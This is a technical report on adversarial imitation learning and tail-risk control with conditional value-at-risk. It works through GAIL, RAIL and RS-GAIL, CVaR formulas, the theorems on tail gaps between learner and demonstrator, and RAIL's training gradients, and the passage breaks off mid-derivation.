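# Adversarial imitation learning that controls tail risk with conditional value-at-risk

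## How adversarial imitation works and how tail risk is measured

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a policy, called the learner, learns a task from the recorded behaviour of a demonstrator, without being given a reward or cost signal. The demonstrator can be a person or another policy. Adversarial imitation learning adds a second model, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, while the learner trains to make the two harder to tell apart.

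*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, the best-known adversarial imitation method. An October 2026 survey, *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, still treats it as the canonical example. GAIL compares how often the learner and demonstrator visit each situation, and those frequencies determine average cost. The average can be low even when a few runs are very costly, which is a problem in surgery or driving. Two later methods therefore use conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the mean cost of the worst share of runs. *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) proposed risk-averse imitation learning, which lowers the learner's CVaR. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018) proposed RS-GAIL, which compares the learner's CVaR with the demonstrator's.

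### Trajectories, costs and visits

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process. At each step, the controller takes an action a in the current state s and incurs a step cost c(s, a). The next state is drawn from a distribution that depends only on s and a. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward as fast as possible, the controller observes 11 numbers and outputs 3. The controller's policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s.

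One run of a policy produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions. Its cost is the discounted sum of the step costs,

C(τ) = c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later steps count for less. Lower is better, and a reward counts as a negative cost. Repeated runs of the same policy usually cost different amounts, because the starting state, the choice of action and the next state can all be random. So a policy has a whole distribution of trajectory costs, of which the mean is one summary.

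To get at the mean, one can count visits. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted expected number of times it visits each state-action pair:

ρ_π(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

Take γ = 0.9 and a pair that the policy visits for certain at step 0, with probability one half at step 2, and never otherwise. Its occupancy is 1 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 1.405. If each visit costs 10, the pair contributes 14.05 to the expected trajectory cost. Adding up such contributions over all pairs gives

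E[C] = Σ_t γ^t Σ_(s,a) P(s_t = s, a_t = a) c(s, a) = Σ_(s,a) ρ_π(s, a) c(s, a).

Swapping the sum over time with the sum over state-action pairs shows that expected cost is the sum of occupancy times step cost. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected cost under every possible step cost, including the demonstrator's unknown one, so an imitator can try to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure without knowing the cost function. Ho and Ermon also use an older result that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one stationary policy (one whose rule does not change over time). Dividing ρ(s, a) by the total occupancy of state s recovers that policy.

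### The GAIL objective

GAIL addresses a setting in which the learner has a fixed set of demonstrator trajectories, cannot ask for more, and receives no cost signal, but can act in the environment. Behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's actions from states, can also be used here, but small errors carry the learner into states that the data do not cover, and the errors compound. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a cost function under which the demonstrator does better than the alternatives, then trains a policy on that cost. Many such algorithms are slow because they solve a full reinforcement learning problem at every step of the search.

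Ho and Ermon showed that the two stages of inverse reinforcement learning together amount to minimising d_ψ(ρ_π, ρ_E) − H(π) over policies π. Here ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the policy and the demonstrator, and H(π) is the causal entropy, which measures how random the policy's choices are. The function ψ penalises candidate cost functions and determines how d_ψ measures the gap between the two occupancy measures.

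The choice of ψ makes the method. With no penalty at all, the solution matches the demonstrator's visits exactly, which sounds ideal and fails in practice: a finite data set leaves most state-action pairs empty, and the learner would have to avoid them merely because nobody recorded them. Earlier "apprenticeship" methods allowed only costs built from a few hand-chosen features. These scale to large problems but generally cannot reproduce the demonstrator unless the features happen to suit. Ho and Ermon's penalty admits any cost function that is negative everywhere and adapts to the demonstrator's data. It leads to this objective:

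min over π, max over D: E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s, a))] − η H(π).

E_π is the expected discounted sum along the learner's trajectories, and E_E is the same for the demonstrator's. The entropy weight η is zero or more. Ho and Ermon set it to zero on all but one of their tasks. They write it as λ, a letter the risk-sensitive papers also use for the weight on CVaR.

D is the discriminator, a network that maps each state-action pair to a number between 0 and 1. Maximising the objective pushes D towards 1 on the learner's pairs and towards 0 on the demonstrator's. The learner then uses log D(s, a) as its step cost. This cost is close to 0 for pairs that look typical of the learner and strongly negative for pairs that look typical of the demonstrator, so minimising it moves the policy towards the demonstrator's behaviour. Some papers swap the labels. In *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks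 from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations* (2020), for example, D is high on the demonstrator's pairs. The labels are worth checking before combining code from two sources, because the wrong sign moves the policy away from the demonstrator's behaviour.

Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Take a gradient ascent step on the discriminator's weights, using the new learner trajectories and the stored demonstrator trajectories.
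3. Score the learner's state-action pairs with the updated discriminator, and estimate for each the discounted sum of log D from there onwards.
4. Take a descent step on the policy to lower that sum, and return to step 1.

Ho and Ermon use the Adam optimiser for the discriminator and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the policy. TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new action probabilities, so that one noisy gradient estimate cannot ruin the policy. The cost in step 3 is a training signal that changes every round and need not resemble the cost the demonstrator had in mind.

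### What the objective minimises

With enough capacity and training, the best discriminator for a fixed policy has a closed form. At each pair it maximises ρ_π log D + ρ_E log(1 − D), and setting the derivative to zero gives

D(s, a) = ρ_π(s, a) / (ρ_π(s, a) + ρ_E(s, a)).

Suppose the learner spends 30% of its discounted visits on one state-action pair and the demonstrator spends 10%. Then D = 0.75 and the learner's cost there is log 0.75, about −0.29. On a second pair, where the shares are reversed, D = 0.25 and the cost is about −1.39. Moving visits from the first pair to the second therefore lowers the learner's cost. Once the two occupancy measures match, D is 0.5 everywhere and every pair has the same cost.

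Putting this D back into the objective gives a measure of distance. Scale both occupancy measures by (1 − γ) so that each sums to 1, and let m be their average. Apart from the entropy term, and up to that same scaling, the objective becomes

KL(ρ_π ‖ m) + KL(ρ_E ‖ m) − 2 log 2.

The two KL terms sum to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the distributions coincide (textbooks often put a factor of one half in front). Ho and Ermon state the equality "up to a constant shift and scaling" in the published version of their paper. More recently, *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates GAIL as Jensen-Shannon divergence minus weighted entropy. The equality holds exactly only for the best possible discriminator, and training moves the discriminator towards that optimum in single gradient steps.

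Wasserstein versions of GAIL replace the classifier with a 1-Lipschitz function f, meaning that its values at any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between those inputs. The learner minimises the largest gap E_π[f] − E_E[f] that any such f can achieve. This gap equals the least movement, counted as amount times distance, needed to turn one set of visits into the other. Neural networks are not automatically 1-Lipschitz, so *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) uses a smooth penalty, *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) uses a penalty on the gradient, and Lacotte and colleagues clip the network's weights at −0.05 and 0.05.

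GAIL imitated demonstrators well in Ho and Ermon's original tests on nine simulated control tasks. Each demonstrator trajectory had about 50 state-action pairs, and performance was scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the demonstrator scored 1. On the larger tasks, GAIL almost always scored at least 0.7. On Humanoid, a walking human figure, it matched the demonstrator with every size of data set, while behavioural cloning never scored above 0.6. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on Reacher, a robot-arm task. GAIL needed few demonstrations, but it took about as many environment samples as TRPO had needed to train the demonstrators from the true reward.

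### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Measuring the tail requires whole trajectories, because a run's cost is judged as a whole. Let Z be the cost of one trajectory. Throughout, α is the tail fraction, meaning the share of trajectories that counts as the tail, so with α = 0.1 the tail is the tenth of trajectories with the highest cost.

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the cost that separates the tail from the rest:

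VaR_α(Z) = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α.

CVaR_α(Z) is the mean cost of the worst fraction α of trajectories. It equals the ordinary mean at α = 1 and rises or stays the same as α shrinks.

For example, if eight of ten equally likely trajectories have a cost of 10, one has a cost of 40 and one has a cost of 100, the mean cost is 22. At α = 0.2, the tail consists of the two worst trajectories, so CVaR is (40 + 100)/2 = 70. VaR is 10, because eight of the ten trajectories have a cost no higher than that.

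Many papers define CVaR as E[Z | Z ≥ VaR], the average of all costs at or above VaR, which is correct for continuous distributions. It is badly wrong here because VaR is 10 and all ten trajectories cost at least that much, so the average includes every trajectory and comes out at 22. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, explain how to correct this by counting only part of the weight of the trajectories exactly at VaR. At α = 0.15, the tail holds one and a half trajectories, so the one costing 100 counts in full and the one costing 40, which is now at VaR, counts half: (100 + 20)/1.5 = 80. Anyone who evaluates a policy on a finite batch of runs can make the same error, because the costs in the batch form a discrete distribution.

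VaR does not depend on how large the costs beyond it are. If the worst trajectory had a cost of 1,000 instead of 100, VaR would still be 10, while CVaR would jump to 520. This sensitivity makes CVaR attractive for a surgical robot, but it also makes CVaR harder to estimate. Sarykalin and colleagues note that estimates of VaR are more stable, and that CVaR can perform relatively poorly on new data when the model of the tail is wrong. With 100 trajectories and α = 0.1, the CVaR estimate is an average of only the ten highest costs.

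### CVaR as a minimisation

Sorting trajectories and averaging the worst is fine for evaluation but awkward inside an optimiser, because the set of worst trajectories changes whenever the policy does. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that avoids the sorting:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[(Z − ν)₊] / α },

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The number ν is a trial threshold. Raising it by one unit adds 1 to the first term and takes P(Z > ν)/α off the second. The two effects balance where the probability of exceeding ν equals α, which is to say at VaR.

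For the ten trajectories at α = 0.2:

| Threshold ν | Mean excess E[(Z − ν)₊] | ν + mean excess / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 110 |
| 10 | 12 | 70 |
| 25 | 9 | 70 |
| 40 | 6 | 70 |
| 60 | 4 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

The minimum is again 70. Every threshold from 10 to 40 gives this minimum, because exactly two trajectories in ten exceed any value from 10 up to 40. VaR is the smallest of these thresholds, 10.

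Rockafellar and Uryasev also proved that minimising over the decision and ν together gives the decision with the lowest CVaR. They were considering portfolios, for which the joint problem is convex and standard solvers find the global optimum. When the policy is a neural network, the problem is convex only in ν. The formula is still useful because it turns a tail average into an ordinary expectation, and E[(Z − ν)₊] can be estimated by its average over a batch of sampled trajectories.

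### CVaR as a worst-case mean

The dual form arrives at the same number by changing the probabilities. Let p(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ under the policy, and multiply it by a weight ζ(τ). Then

CVaR_α(Z) = max over ζ of Σ_τ p(τ) ζ(τ) C(τ),

subject to 0 ≤ ζ(τ) ≤ 1/α and to the new probabilities p(τ) ζ(τ) summing to 1. As *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) puts it, the probability of any outcome may grow by a factor of at most 1/α. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) describes 1/α as a perturbation budget, smallest at α = 1, where no reweighting is possible.

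In the example, 1/α is 5, so no trajectory's probability can exceed 0.5. To maximize the mean cost, an adversary assigns probability 0.5 to the trajectory with cost 100, 0.5 to the one with cost 40, and zero to the eight with lower costs. The mean is then 50 + 20 = 70. At α = 0.15 the cap is two thirds, and the same greedy rule gives 66.7 + 13.3 = 80, with no special treatment for the trajectory at the boundary.

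This form of CVaR reweights trajectories and therefore the state-action pairs inside them. In the example at α = 0.2, the visits in the two costly runs count five times and all other visits drop out. CVaR is then the sum of step costs weighted by the reweighted occupancy measure, just as the mean is the sum weighted by the ordinary one. Lacotte and colleagues build RS-GAIL on this identity. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) proves that CVaR also equals the worst expected cost when an adversary may alter the transition probabilities at every step, within a budget that limits the product of its changes along the trajectory. A policy with low CVaR therefore has some protection against errors in the model of the environment as well as against bad luck.

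The demonstrator's cost function is unknown during training, so RAIL and RS-GAIL both compute CVaR on trajectory sums of discriminator scores. Their evaluations in a simulator instead use the task's own cost, which is available there. Reducing the tail risk of the discriminator scores does not guarantee lower tail risk in the task's cost.

### Converting each paper's α

Some papers use α for the fraction of trajectories in the tail, and others use it for the fraction outside the tail. Some authors call even the tail fraction a "confidence level", so the factor in front of the excess term is a safer guide than the name. The factor is 1/α if α is the tail fraction and 1/(1 − α) if α is the fraction outside the tail.

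| Source | Its symbol for the level | Its value for the worst tenth | Tail fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santara and colleagues | α, a confidence level | 0.9 | 1 − α |
| Lacotte and colleagues | α, named a confidence level | 0.1 | α |
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | β (their α is the threshold ν) | 0.9 | 1 − β |
| Sarykalin and colleagues | α, a confidence level | 0.9 | 1 − α |
| *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* | α, named a confidence level | 0.1 | α |
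| *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* | α, for payoffs (the tail is the lowest payoffs) | 0.1 | α, after changing the sign of the payoff |

The RAIL experiments use a confidence level of 0.9, which is α = 0.1 in this report's notation. The paper's risk-neutral limit, "α → 0", corresponds to a tail fraction of 1. The RS-GAIL experiments use α = 0.3 in both the paper's notation and this report's. The published tail figures therefore describe tails of different sizes, which can change the CVaR substantially. The ten trajectories above have a CVaR of 100 at α = 0.1 and 50 at α = 0.3.

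## Deciding whether matching the average is enough

Equal occupancy measures guarantee equal expected cost. They guarantee equal tails only if the match is exact and the demonstrator's policy is Markov, meaning that its choices depend only on the current state. If the match is only close, the gap in CVaR can be many times larger than the gap in expected cost. If the demonstrator reacts to costs it has already incurred, the imitator can have a heavier tail even when the match is exact.

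### An exact match to a Markov demonstrator

Division recovers a stationary Markov policy from its occupancy measure because the policy picks action a with the same probability π(a|s) on every visit to state s:

ρ_π(s, a) = ρ_π(s) π(a|s).

If a state has occupancy 1.6 and the pair of that state and action a has occupancy 1.2, the policy must choose a there with probability 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. Any other stationary Markov policy with the same occupancy measure gives the same quotient, so the two policies agree in every state they visit. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state times the probabilities of its actions and transitions. The environment fixes the starting-state and transition probabilities, and the policies agree on the action probabilities, so every trajectory is equally likely under both policies. Their trajectory costs therefore have the same distribution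 under any cost function, and the same CVaR at every α.

Ho and Ermon rely on an older result, the one-to-one correspondence between policies and occupancy measures. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) proves it for finite sets of states and actions. The proof starts from a flow equation, in which the occupancy of a state equals its starting probability plus γ times the occupancy that flows in from state-action pairs. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy this equation are the occupancy measure of the policy found by dividing each state-action pair's number by the total for its state. Conversely, a fixed policy's occupancies solve a linear system that has only one solution because γ is below 1.

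Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes has the same theorem, which *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) restates as a one-to-one mapping. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds the qualification that the policy is arbitrary in unreachable states. This is harmless while the environment stays the same, because neither policy reaches those states. But a robot that starts from a new position or walks on a new surface may well reach them, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

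The word "stationary" also matters, because GAIL's occupancy measure sums visits over time and so discards the step number, which a Markov policy can depend on when the horizon is finite. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, illustrate this with a task that has one state and two actions, "continue" and "stop". Suppose the demonstrator always continues twice and then stops. With γ = 0.9, its occupancy is 1.9 for continuing and 0.81 for stopping, so the stationary policy with the same occupancy continues with probability 1.9/2.71, about 0.70. That policy stops at once in 30% of its runs and takes more than six steps in 12%. If every step costs 1, both policies have a mean discounted cost of 2.71. The demonstrator's CVaR is also 2.71, because all its runs are alike, but the stationary policy's CVaR at α = 0.1 is about 6.3. Including the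 step number in the state removes this difference.

A learner can't match the demonstrator exactly from real data, because it has to estimate the demonstrator's occupancy measure from a finite set of trajectories. If an event occurs in 2% of runs, the chance that it is missing from a set of 20 trajectories is about two thirds. The learner could then match the recorded visits perfectly and still have no example of how the demonstrator handles that event.

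### A close match

Lacotte and colleagues ask how far apart the tails can be when the occupancy measures are close but not equal. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance W between the two sets of visits. Their Theorem 3 considers every environment, every learner policy and every 1-Lipschitz step cost for which W(ρ_π, ρ_E) ≤ δ. Let Δ be the largest amount by which the learner's CVaR can exceed the demonstrator's under those conditions. Then

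Δ ≥ δ/α.

The gap can be ten times the distance between the occupancy measures at α = 0.1, and a hundred times at α = 0.01. But the expected costs can differ by at most δ, which follows from the definition of W.

A task with a single decision can reach this figure. The demonstrator always picks action 0, and the cost of an action is its size. The learner picks action 0 in 90% of runs and action 10 in the other 10%. Matching the learner's visits to the demonstrator's means moving a tenth of them a distance of 10, so δ = 1. The mean costs are 1 for the learner and 0 for the demonstrator. At α = 0.1, the learner's CVaR is 10 and the demonstrator's is 0, so the gap is exactly δ/α.

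The published proof is more general and works with whole trajectories. It defines the distance between two trajectories as the discounted sum of the distances between their state-action pairs at each step. If a step cost is 1-Lipschitz on pairs, the trajectory cost is then 1-Lipschitz on trajectories. So if the trajectory distributions of two policies are within δ of each other, their occupancy measures are too. Every learner that is close in trajectories is therefore also close in occupancy, and the worst CVaR gap over the larger set, those close in occupancy, is at least the worst gap over the smaller set, those close in trajectories. For the smaller set, Lacotte and colleagues cite a 2013 theorem by Pichler that gives δ/α.

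The factor 1/α arises because the error can be concentrated in the tail. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes how to approach the worst case within a Wasserstein distance r by moving a small share q of the probability a distance r/q, which keeps the total movement at r for any q. If q is at most α, all of the added cost can fall in the tail, where CVaR averages it over a fraction α of the runs instead of all of them. Pichler's theorem allows any distribution within the distance, but a learner and a demonstrator share one environment, and Lacotte and colleagues do not show that two policies can produce the required shift. In the single-decision task, two policies can produce it, provided that two actions can lie δ/α apart.

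The same average error can thus have very different effects on the tail. Suppose that every demonstrator run costs 10 and that the learner's runs cost 11 on average:

| Learner runs with extra cost | Extra cost in each | Gap in mean | Gap in CVaR, α = 0.1 | Gap in CVaR, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

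A bound in the other direction requires the costs themselves to be close. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares return distributions, which are the distributions of a run's total reward or cost. If the learner's and the demonstrator's return distributions are within Wasserstein distance ε of each other, their CVaRs differ by at most ε/α. The paper uses rewards, so its tail is the lowest returns, but the same bound holds for costs.

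If two policies' return distributions are within Wasserstein distance ε, their CVaRs at tail fraction α differ by at most ε/α. This follows from writing CVaR as the minimum, over thresholds ν, of the expected value of ν + (Z − ν)₊/α, where Z is a trajectory's cost. At a fixed threshold, changing Z by one unit changes this expression by at most 1/α. The expectations for the two policies therefore differ by at most ε/α at every threshold, and so do their minima. *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) proves the bound in this way, writing the tail fraction as 1 − α. To guarantee that the CVaRs are within one unit of cost at α = 0.1, the return distributions have to be within 0.1 of each other. Knowing the demonstrator's distribution does not in general allow a smaller factor than 1/α. *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds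 of Risk Measures* (2023) finds that the factor for distributions near a given one is the same as the factor over all distributions.

Both results include the factor 1/α, but ε and δ measure different things. A small ε guarantees similar tails. Policies can make nearly the same visits but combine them into very different runs, so a small δ doesn't guarantee similar tails, and the gap can exceed δ/α.

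Theorem 3 assumes the worst available environment, cost function and learner errors, so it also gives no probability of a large tail gap in a real task. If training spreads the errors evenly over runs, the tail gap is no larger than the gap in the mean, as in the table's first row. One good reason to expect the errors to be somewhat concentrated in a few runs is that GAIL's objective gives little weight to rare mistakes. If a pedestrian steps into the road in one run out of a hundred, and the demonstrator brakes but the learner does not, the two differ in only a few time steps per hundred runs. The discriminator then gets few examples of the mistake, although its cost may be enormous. But many rare states are harmless, and a learner can also make its worst mistakes in common ones. Experience with GAIL is also mixed, as Lacotte and colleagues did not see the poor tails that Santara and colleagues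 had reported.

### A demonstrator that remembers earlier costs

In one example, a task has two steps and no discounting. The first state has a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The second state is the same either way, and there the controller chooses an action with a cost of 0 or 1. The demonstrator remembers the first cost and always chooses the action with the other cost, so every run has a total cost of 1.

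In the second state, the demonstrator takes each action in half of its runs. The Markov policy with the same occupancy measure therefore chooses between them with equal probability, whatever the first cost was:

| First cost | Second cost | Total | Probability, demonstrator | Probability, Markov policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
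| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/4 |

The demonstrator and the Markov policy both have a mean total cost of 1, but at α = 0.25 the demonstrator's CVaR is 1 and the Markov policy's is 2. The best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 on every state-action pair, so it gives GAIL no signal for reducing this difference. More demonstrations would not help, because the policies differ in which costs occur together in one run, and the occupancy measure does not record that.

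No other Markov policy reproduces the demonstrator's totals. If a policy takes the costly action with probability q, the two costs are equal with probability (1 − q)/2 + q/2 = 1/2. The total is then 0 or 2 instead of 1, so the Wasserstein distance from the demonstrator's return distribution is 0.5 for every q. Lazzati and Metelli prove a similar result for a three-step task, in which every Markov policy is at least 0.5 away from the demonstrator.

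Adding a tail term would not restore the compensation, which requires a policy that can use the cost accumulated so far. A Markov policy can lower its CVaR to 1 here by always taking the zero-cost action, but its mean cost is then 0.5 and it no longer imitates the demonstrator. In a real task, that action may also have other drawbacks. Lazzati and Metelli object that RAIL and RS-GAIL both train Markov policies, although the best policy for the risk-sensitive problem is generally non-Markov.

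The mismatch can arise with any demonstrator that has memory. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with discounting, every policy, even one whose choices depend on the whole history of the run, has the same occupancy measure as some Markov policy. They also prove that this Markov policy can produce every run that the original can. It can also produce additional runs, such as those with totals of 0 and 2 above. Its worst possible run is therefore at least as costly as the demonstrator's, and in the limit as α approaches zero, its CVaR is no lower than the demonstrator's.

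At larger tail fractions the error can go the other way. Suppose a data set pools two drivers, one who always takes an option with cost 0 at both of two steps and one who always takes an option with cost 1. Each driver follows a Markov policy, but in the pooled data the second choice depends on the first, because the first reveals who is driving. Syed and colleagues call such a combination a mixed policy and show how to convert it into a stationary policy with the same mean, but the conversion changes the tail. The pooled runs cost 0 or 2 with equal chance, whereas the stationary policy (with the step number in its state) again has totals of 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. At α = 0.5, CVaR is 2 for the pooled drivers and 1.5 for the imitator. The imitator has a lighter tail here only because it switches between the two driving styles mid-run, which may be dangerous in a real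 car.

The problem is harder to notice when the state carries a faint trace of the earlier cost. In the compensation example, suppose the second state's position is 0 after a free start and 0.01 after a costly one. The demonstrator can now compensate based on position alone, so its policy is Markov and an exact match would reproduce its tail. A learner that ignores the trace and chooses at random is only 0.005 away in occupancy, because half of its second-step visits need to move by 0.01. At α = 0.25, δ/α is 0.02, but the actual CVaR gap is still 1. GAIL's ideal classifier would separate the two positions however close they were. A 1-Lipschitz discriminator can separate them only by their distance of 0.01, and an ordinary network may not learn the distinction from limited data.

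People may well behave this way, and Lazzati and Metelli give them as an example of demonstrators that may not be Markov. A driver who has lost time may speed up, and an investor who has made a loss may become cautious. Policies that minimise CVaR also generally need memory. Matching visits is therefore especially likely to fall short for the demonstrators whose tails are most worth copying.

### What to measure before adding a tail term

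Before any adversarial training, the data can be checked for signs that the demonstrator uses memory by comparing the actions chosen in the same or very similar states after low-cost and high-cost beginnings. In the compensation example, the demonstrator takes the costly action after every zero-cost start and never after a costly one. If states rarely repeat, an alternative is to train one model to predict the demonstrator's action from the current state and a second to predict it from the state, the step number and the cost so far, then test both on held-out trajectories. If the second model is clearly better, the demonstrator either uses memory or can see something the recorded state leaves out. In both cases, the remedy is to give the policy and the discriminator the missing information. If several people supplied the data, the test should also include the demonstrator's identity.

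The next step is to train ordinary GAIL, freeze the policy and run it many times in the environment where it will operate. Scoring these runs and the demonstrator's with the same task cost allows a comparison of their means, their CVaRs at the α that matters for the application, and their full distributions. Rarer failures require more runs. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 100 and a 5% chance with a batch of 300. A simulator can usually produce more of the learner's runs easily, so the demonstrator's tail is often the less certain of the two. Resampling the recorded runs with replacement gives a rough range for each CVaR, but it cannot add a kind of failure that never occurred in the recordings.

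If the CVaR gap is about as large as the gap in the mean, the learner is worse by a similar amount in most runs. Improving the average match, through more demonstrations or longer training, should then come before adding a tail term. If the CVaR gap is several times larger, the next step is to examine the costly runs one by one. If those runs pass through states that the demonstrations barely cover, the likely problem is missing data, and weighting the runs more heavily will not supply what the demonstrator would have done there. If the demonstrations cover those states well and the memory test showed no problem, a tail term is reasonable to try.

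Without a task cost, an evaluator cannot measure the tail of the trajectory cost. The evaluator can use falls, collisions, forced stops and unusually long runs as substitutes, provided they are chosen before seeing the learner's results.

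## Lowering the learner's own tail with RAIL

RAIL keeps GAIL's training loop and adds a penalty on the learner's worst runs. Algorithms for minimising a mix of mean cost and CVaR already existed, but they required a known cost function. Santara and colleagues used the discriminator's score as the cost instead. The penalty itself uses no demonstrator data, because they wanted to lower the learner's tail risk regardless of the demonstrator's attitude to risk.

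### The objective

RAIL gives every run of the learner a trajectory score:

S(τ) = c(D(s₀, a₀)) + γ c(D(s₁, a₁)) + γ² c(D(s₂, a₂)) + …

As in GAIL, D is close to 1 on pairs that look typical of the learner. Santara and colleagues require only that the cost c(D) increase with D. The natural choice is GAIL's step cost, c(D) = log D, which Lacotte and colleagues use when they restate RAIL. The formulas below use it too.

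An order-preserving c fixes the ranking of single steps but not the ranking of whole runs. For example, suppose one two-step run has D = 0.5 at both steps and another has 0.9 and then 0.2, with no discounting and higher scores being worse. With c(D) = log D, their scores are −1.39 and −1.71, so the first run is worse. With c(D) = D, their scores are 1.0 and 1.1, so the second is worse. Run length also affects the ranking. Since log D is negative, every extra step lowers the score, and runs that end early tend to land in the tail. The function −log(1 − D) is also order-preserving but positive, so it tends to put long runs in the tail.

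As in GAIL, the sign of the cost must match the discriminator's labels. In the software library imitation, D is 1 for the demonstrator and 0 for the learner, so the cost is log(1 − D) and the library trains on the reward −log(1 − D). With this convention, RAIL's tail consists of the runs with the lowest total reward. Using log D as the cost would instead penalize the runs that look most like the demonstrator's.

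The full objective adds λ times the Rockafellar-Uryasev expression to GAIL:

min over π and ν, max over D: E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s, a))] − H(π) + λ { ν + E_π[(S(τ) − ν)₊] / α }.

Training adjusts the policy π and the threshold ν to lower the objective, and the discriminator D to raise it. Only the second term involves the demonstrator, and it pushes D down. Without it, D would move to 1 everywhere, because both terms containing the learner's scores increase with D.

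Computing CVaR requires the best ν for each discriminator D, but this objective fixes ν before D is chosen, which can give a different value. Training updates the variables in turn, so ν is only approximately optimal for the current discriminator in any case.

The penalty changes what the discriminator learns. For a given set of tail runs, the best D follows from the same calculation as in GAIL. Let ρ_tail be the distorted occupancy measure, which here counts only the visits in the tail runs, scaled up by 1/α. Then

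D(s, a) = (ρ_π + λ ρ_tail) / (ρ_π + λ ρ_tail + ρ_E),

with every ρ taken at (s, a). Suppose a pair accounts for 10% of the learner's discounted visits and 10% of the demonstrator's. GAIL's ideal discriminator gives it 0.5. If the pair makes up 40% of visits in the learner's tail runs and λ = 0.5, RAIL's discriminator gives it 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, although the learner visits it exactly as often as the demonstrator does. The higher score also helps to keep those runs in the tail at the next round.

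Santara and colleagues recommend RAIL even when GAIL's costs have no heavy tail. If the scores follow a normal distribution, CVaR equals the mean plus a constant times the standard deviation. The constant is about 1.75 at α = 0.1. The CVaR penalty then lowers both the mean and the standard deviation of the scores.

### One training iteration

Each iteration of RAIL has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and record a batch of trajectories.
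2. Compute S(τ) for each run with the current discriminator, and estimate the tail term as ν plus the average excess over ν divided by α.
3. Take GAIL's ascent step on the discriminator with Adam, adding λ times the gradient of the tail term.
4. Take GAIL's TRPO step on the policy, again adding λ times the gradient of the tail term.
5. Take a gradient descent step on ν.

The published pseudocode uses the updated discriminator for the GAIL part of step 4 but estimates the tail term once, before the update. An implementer should rescore the runs after step 3, so that both parts of the policy gradient use the same cost. The pseudocode also lists a hyperparameter β that no step uses, and its symbol for the trajectory score, a letter D, is easy to mistake for the discriminator.

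RAIL needs no runs beyond those GAIL already collects. But the learner still has to act in the environment while its policy is poor, and the penalty cannot make those early runs safe. Santara and colleagues suggest training in a simulator with real demonstrations, but they did not test this.

### The three gradients

The policy gradient comes from the effect of the policy on which runs occur. Changing the policy's weights θ changes the probability p(τ) of a run, while the score of that run stays the same under a fixed discriminator. Because ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient of the tail term is

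(1/α) E_π[ ∇_θ log p(τ) · (S(τ) − ν)₊ ], where ∇_θ log p(τ) = Σ_t ∇_θ log π(a_t|s_t).

The starting-state and transition probabilities drop out because they do not depend on θ. Only runs that score above ν contribute to this term, each in proportion to its excess over ν. Suppose a batch has ten runs, α = 0.2 and ν = −60. Eight runs score below −60, one scores −50 and one scores −20. The excesses are 10 and 40, and dividing by αN = 2 gives weights of 5 and 20. The policy step makes the actions in both runs less likely, four times as strongly in the worse one.

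GAIL's own gradient weights each action only by the costs that come after it. RAIL's tail gradient instead weights every action in a run by the amount by which the whole run's cost exceeds ν, because costs incurred before an action also help determine whether the run crosses ν. A good action in a bad run is therefore penalized in that batch, and only averaging over many runs corrects this.

For the discriminator, the runs are fixed and the scores change. With w for the discriminator's weights, the correct gradient is

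(1/α) E_π[ 1{S(τ) ≥ ν} · Σ_t γ^t ∇_w log D_w(s_t, a_t) ],

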